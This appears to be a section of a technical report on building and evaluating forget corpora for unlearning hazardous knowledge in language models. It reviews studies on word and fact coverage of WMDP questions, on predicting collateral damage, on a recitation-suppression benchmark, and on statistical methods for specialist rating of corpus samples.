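A relevant and varied corpus can still leave out much of what an attacker needs. *SHRED* includes the only published attempt to measure coverage of the WMDP questions. It took every word of at least seven letters from each correct answer, except very common words, and checked whether any of them appeared in the official corpus. At least one did for 92.9% of biology questions and 46.1% of cybersecurity questions. With words from the questions instead, the figures were 100.0% and 99.9%, which shows only that a field's general terms are widespread.

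Finding a word from an answer in the corpus is weak evidence that the corpus covers the answer. For example, the test would count the baking answer "bake at 250 degrees" as covered if the corpus mentioned that two of the bakers hold degrees in chemistry. The test can also miss answers that the corpus does cover. It would count "Feed the dough every twelve hours" as missing even if the corpus explained it, because the answer has no word of seven letters.

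The researchers examined five of the cybersecurity matches and found that four were coincidences. A question about how Windows stores passwords matched on "special" because a document about attacking a phone's graphics memory contained the word "specially". Another question matched on "address", which in the answer meant a location in memory and in the document meant a network device's identifier. In the fifth match, the document taught a command of the same form as the answer but with a different setting.

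From this, they estimate that the corpus actually teaches the answers to 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. One match in five would give about 9%, but a sample of five is so small that it is consistent with anything from 2% to 29%. They also took the first five matches they found rather than a random sample. The estimate is best treated as a reason for caution about the 46.1% figure.

A developer can match facts instead of words by breaking the text into triplets of subject, relation and object, such as "loaf, baked at, 250 degrees". Kim and colleagues build their forget corpora this way in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025), which defines coverage as the share of a target's triplets that the generated text captures. It sensibly counts only triplets the model could answer correctly before unlearning, since a model can't forget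 what it never learned. When the researchers prompted for one relation at a time, coverage rose and the model kept more of its other knowledge. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li and colleagues normally required their questions about famous people to reach at least 90% coverage. When they lowered this requirement, the models forgot less, while related knowledge stayed about the same.

So coverage predicts forgetting when the target is a person or a fictional world. The link is much weaker for hazardous biology, where a random 5% of the official corpus lowered the WMDP score as much as the whole corpus did. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* similarly found that masking up to about 30% of the forget text made little difference. The unlearning method also matters. *SHRED*'s method, which suppresses particular tokens in the forget text, lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score by only three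 to five points, except at settings that also badly damaged general ability. *SHRED* attributes this to the corpus's low coverage and suggests that RMU does better on the test because it disrupts reasoning about the whole field. If this is right, a developer who uses RMU could have a corpus with serious gaps and not notice from the score.

### Predicting the damage

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) compare the forget corpus with the text the model should keep, whereas the checks above look at the corpus by itself or compare it with the hazard. They built 100 forget corpora, ten on each of ten topics, with 50 Wikipedia passages in each. They used three methods to make two models unlearn each corpus, then measured how much worse the models had become at predicting the forget passages, other passages on the same topic, and passages on different topics.

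With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose on average to 5.2 times its old value on the forget passages, 3.8 times on the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. The amount of damage also varied with the choice of forget corpus, even when all the settings stayed the same. To compare corpora, Su and colleagues define a damage ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\log r_e}{\log r_f}$$

where *r* is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before it, *f* stands for the forget corpus and *e* for the text being tested. A ratio of 0 means no damage outside the forget corpus, and 1 means that the model lost as much on the other text as on its target. The averages above give about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

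They trained simple statistical models to predict this ratio, without running any unlearning, from 80 features of the texts, such as length, vocabulary and position in embedding space. The strongest single predictor was the distance between the center of the forget corpus and the center of the text to keep, with worse damage when the two were closer. Features of the forget corpus alone were weaker predictors, which may partly explain why diversity scores predict so little.

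It isn't clear how accurate the predictions are. For one method, UNDIAL, Su and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between predicted and actual damage on topics left out of training, but another of their tables gives 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama, under what they describe as the same procedure. Even a correlation of 0.59 would help a developer decide which corpora to inspect first. However, the predictions cover only damage, not forgetting. Su and colleagues also did not test RMU, which they warn may behave differently, and their encyclopedia topics are much further apart than dangerous virology is from vaccine research.

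### When the right text still does damage

*CleanSlate*, a benchmark that Jha and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, comes close to testing the case where a developer could find exactly the right text for a forget corpus. It covers songs and books that a model can recite word for word, not hazards. Each request names up to 50 works that the model should stop reciting, and a selection method must build a forget corpus from that request.

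The benchmark counts a passage as recitable if the model, given 100 characters, assigns a probability of at least 0.1% to the exact 100 characters that follow. Jha and colleagues tried three kinds of text search. Two used BM25 on different collections of training text. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the work and gives rare words more weight. The third looked for the longest exact matches. For comparison, they built a corpus from the passages that the benchmark tests. The results below are averages over six models, all unlearned with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO.

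| How the text was chosen | Fall in recitable passages, requested works | Fall, other works | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.5 points |
| BM25, later training text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.0 points |
| Longest exact matches | 21.6% | 26.2% | −0.4 points |
| The tested passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% | −5.5 points |

With all three searches, the models lost slightly more of the works they were supposed to keep than of those they were supposed to forget. Using the tested passages made the suppression stronger, but it still wasn't selective. Llama-3.1-8B stopped reciting any of the works, including those it was supposed to keep, and its score on a set of hard reasoning problems fell by 38 points. The corpora differed in size, which may explain part of the gap between the results from the searches and those from the tested passages.

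The searches were difficult because famous lyrics appear in many kinds of documents. "Never Gonna Give You Up" matched at least 147 documents in one collection, and its lines appeared elsewhere in a food review and as filler text in a programming answer. About 20% of one recent song matched text from before its release because the song quotes a poem from 1910. As with *SHRED*'s word matches, shared text doesn't show which document the model learned from.

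With the same search results, UNDIAL suppressed 84.5% to 98.2% of the requested passages, averaged over three of the models, so the searches don't fully explain the weak suppression either. But it also suppressed at least 79% of the other passages. No combination that thoroughly suppressed the requested works left the rest intact. The tested passages have perfect precision and coverage by the benchmark's standard, so a corpus can pass both checks and still do a lot of damage. Results may differ for hazardous knowledge, but it has no exact wording to search for, so finding the right text will probably be harder.

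### Rating a sample by hand

The automatic measures don't show whether a passage would help someone do harm, so specialists still have to read some of the text. They should start by turning the threat model into a list of facts and skills, each specific enough that two people would agree on whether a passage teaches it. "Understands fermentation" is too vague, while "knows what to do when dough doesn't rise" is about right. They also need a list of neighboring knowledge to keep, such as vaccine design. The list of hazards needs as much protection as the withheld WMDP questions.

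Next, the developer draws a random sample from the text that training will use. That text can be much less than the whole corpus. Zhu and colleagues' RMU runs, for example, limited passages to 512 tokens, about 6% of a typical official cybersecurity passage. Two specialists then separately rate each sampled passage as usable for harm, relevant in vocabulary only, or off topic, without knowing which corpus it came from.

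Suppose they rate 200 passages and judge 140 to be relevant, so that estimated precision is 70%. The usual 95% interval is

$$0.70\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{200}}\approx 0.70\pm 0.06$$

or about 64% to 76%. In a corpus of 20,000 passages, that leaves between 4,700 and 7,300 irrelevant ones. Halving the margin would take four times as many ratings. The interval reflects only the luck of the draw, so the developer should also report how often the specialists disagreed.

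"Relevant" is still a generous standard, because a passage can meet it with only the field's vocabulary. If only 50 of the 140 relevant passages in the sample of 200 contain anything usable, precision for the hazard itself is 25%, with an interval of 19% to 31%. If the specialists find no usable passages in the sample, up to about 1.5% of the corpus could still be usable, or 300 passages in 20,000.

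The same sample can't measure coverage, because a fact that appears in one passage out of 5,000 will almost certainly not be in it. For each item on the list, the developer should instead search the whole corpus for the 20 or so passages closest to it in meaning and have a specialist decide whether any of them teaches it. Asking the target model about each item beforehand shows which ones it has to forget.

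For example, suppose the list has 60 items and the model has learned 40 of them, 25 facts and 15 skills. If the corpus covers 21 of those facts and five of the skills, coverage is 26 out of 40, or 65%. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that the corpus covers 84% of the facts but only a third of the skills. The developer can then look for or generate text on the missing skills. Items that the corpus covers but the model hasn't learned are candidates for removal, given the damage that Kim and colleagues traced to never-learned facts.

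Even if the corpus covers an item, RMU may not train on any passage that teaches it. If 20 passages out of 20,000 teach a fact and RMU draws 400 passages at random, there is a 67% chance that it draws none of the 20. Spreading the draws evenly over the list would fix this without drawing more passages.

Nobody appears to have tested whether ratings like these predict what a model forgets, and the results with random 5% samples suggest that for RMU they may not predict the test score. The ratings could still predict whether the knowledge stays forgotten after further training. A developer can test this in a short pilot by running the planned unlearning method on two corpora with very different ratings, or on one corpus and a scrambled copy with the same vocabulary. The developer should draw test questions from both lists and ask them after unlearning and again after a little training on harmless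 text.
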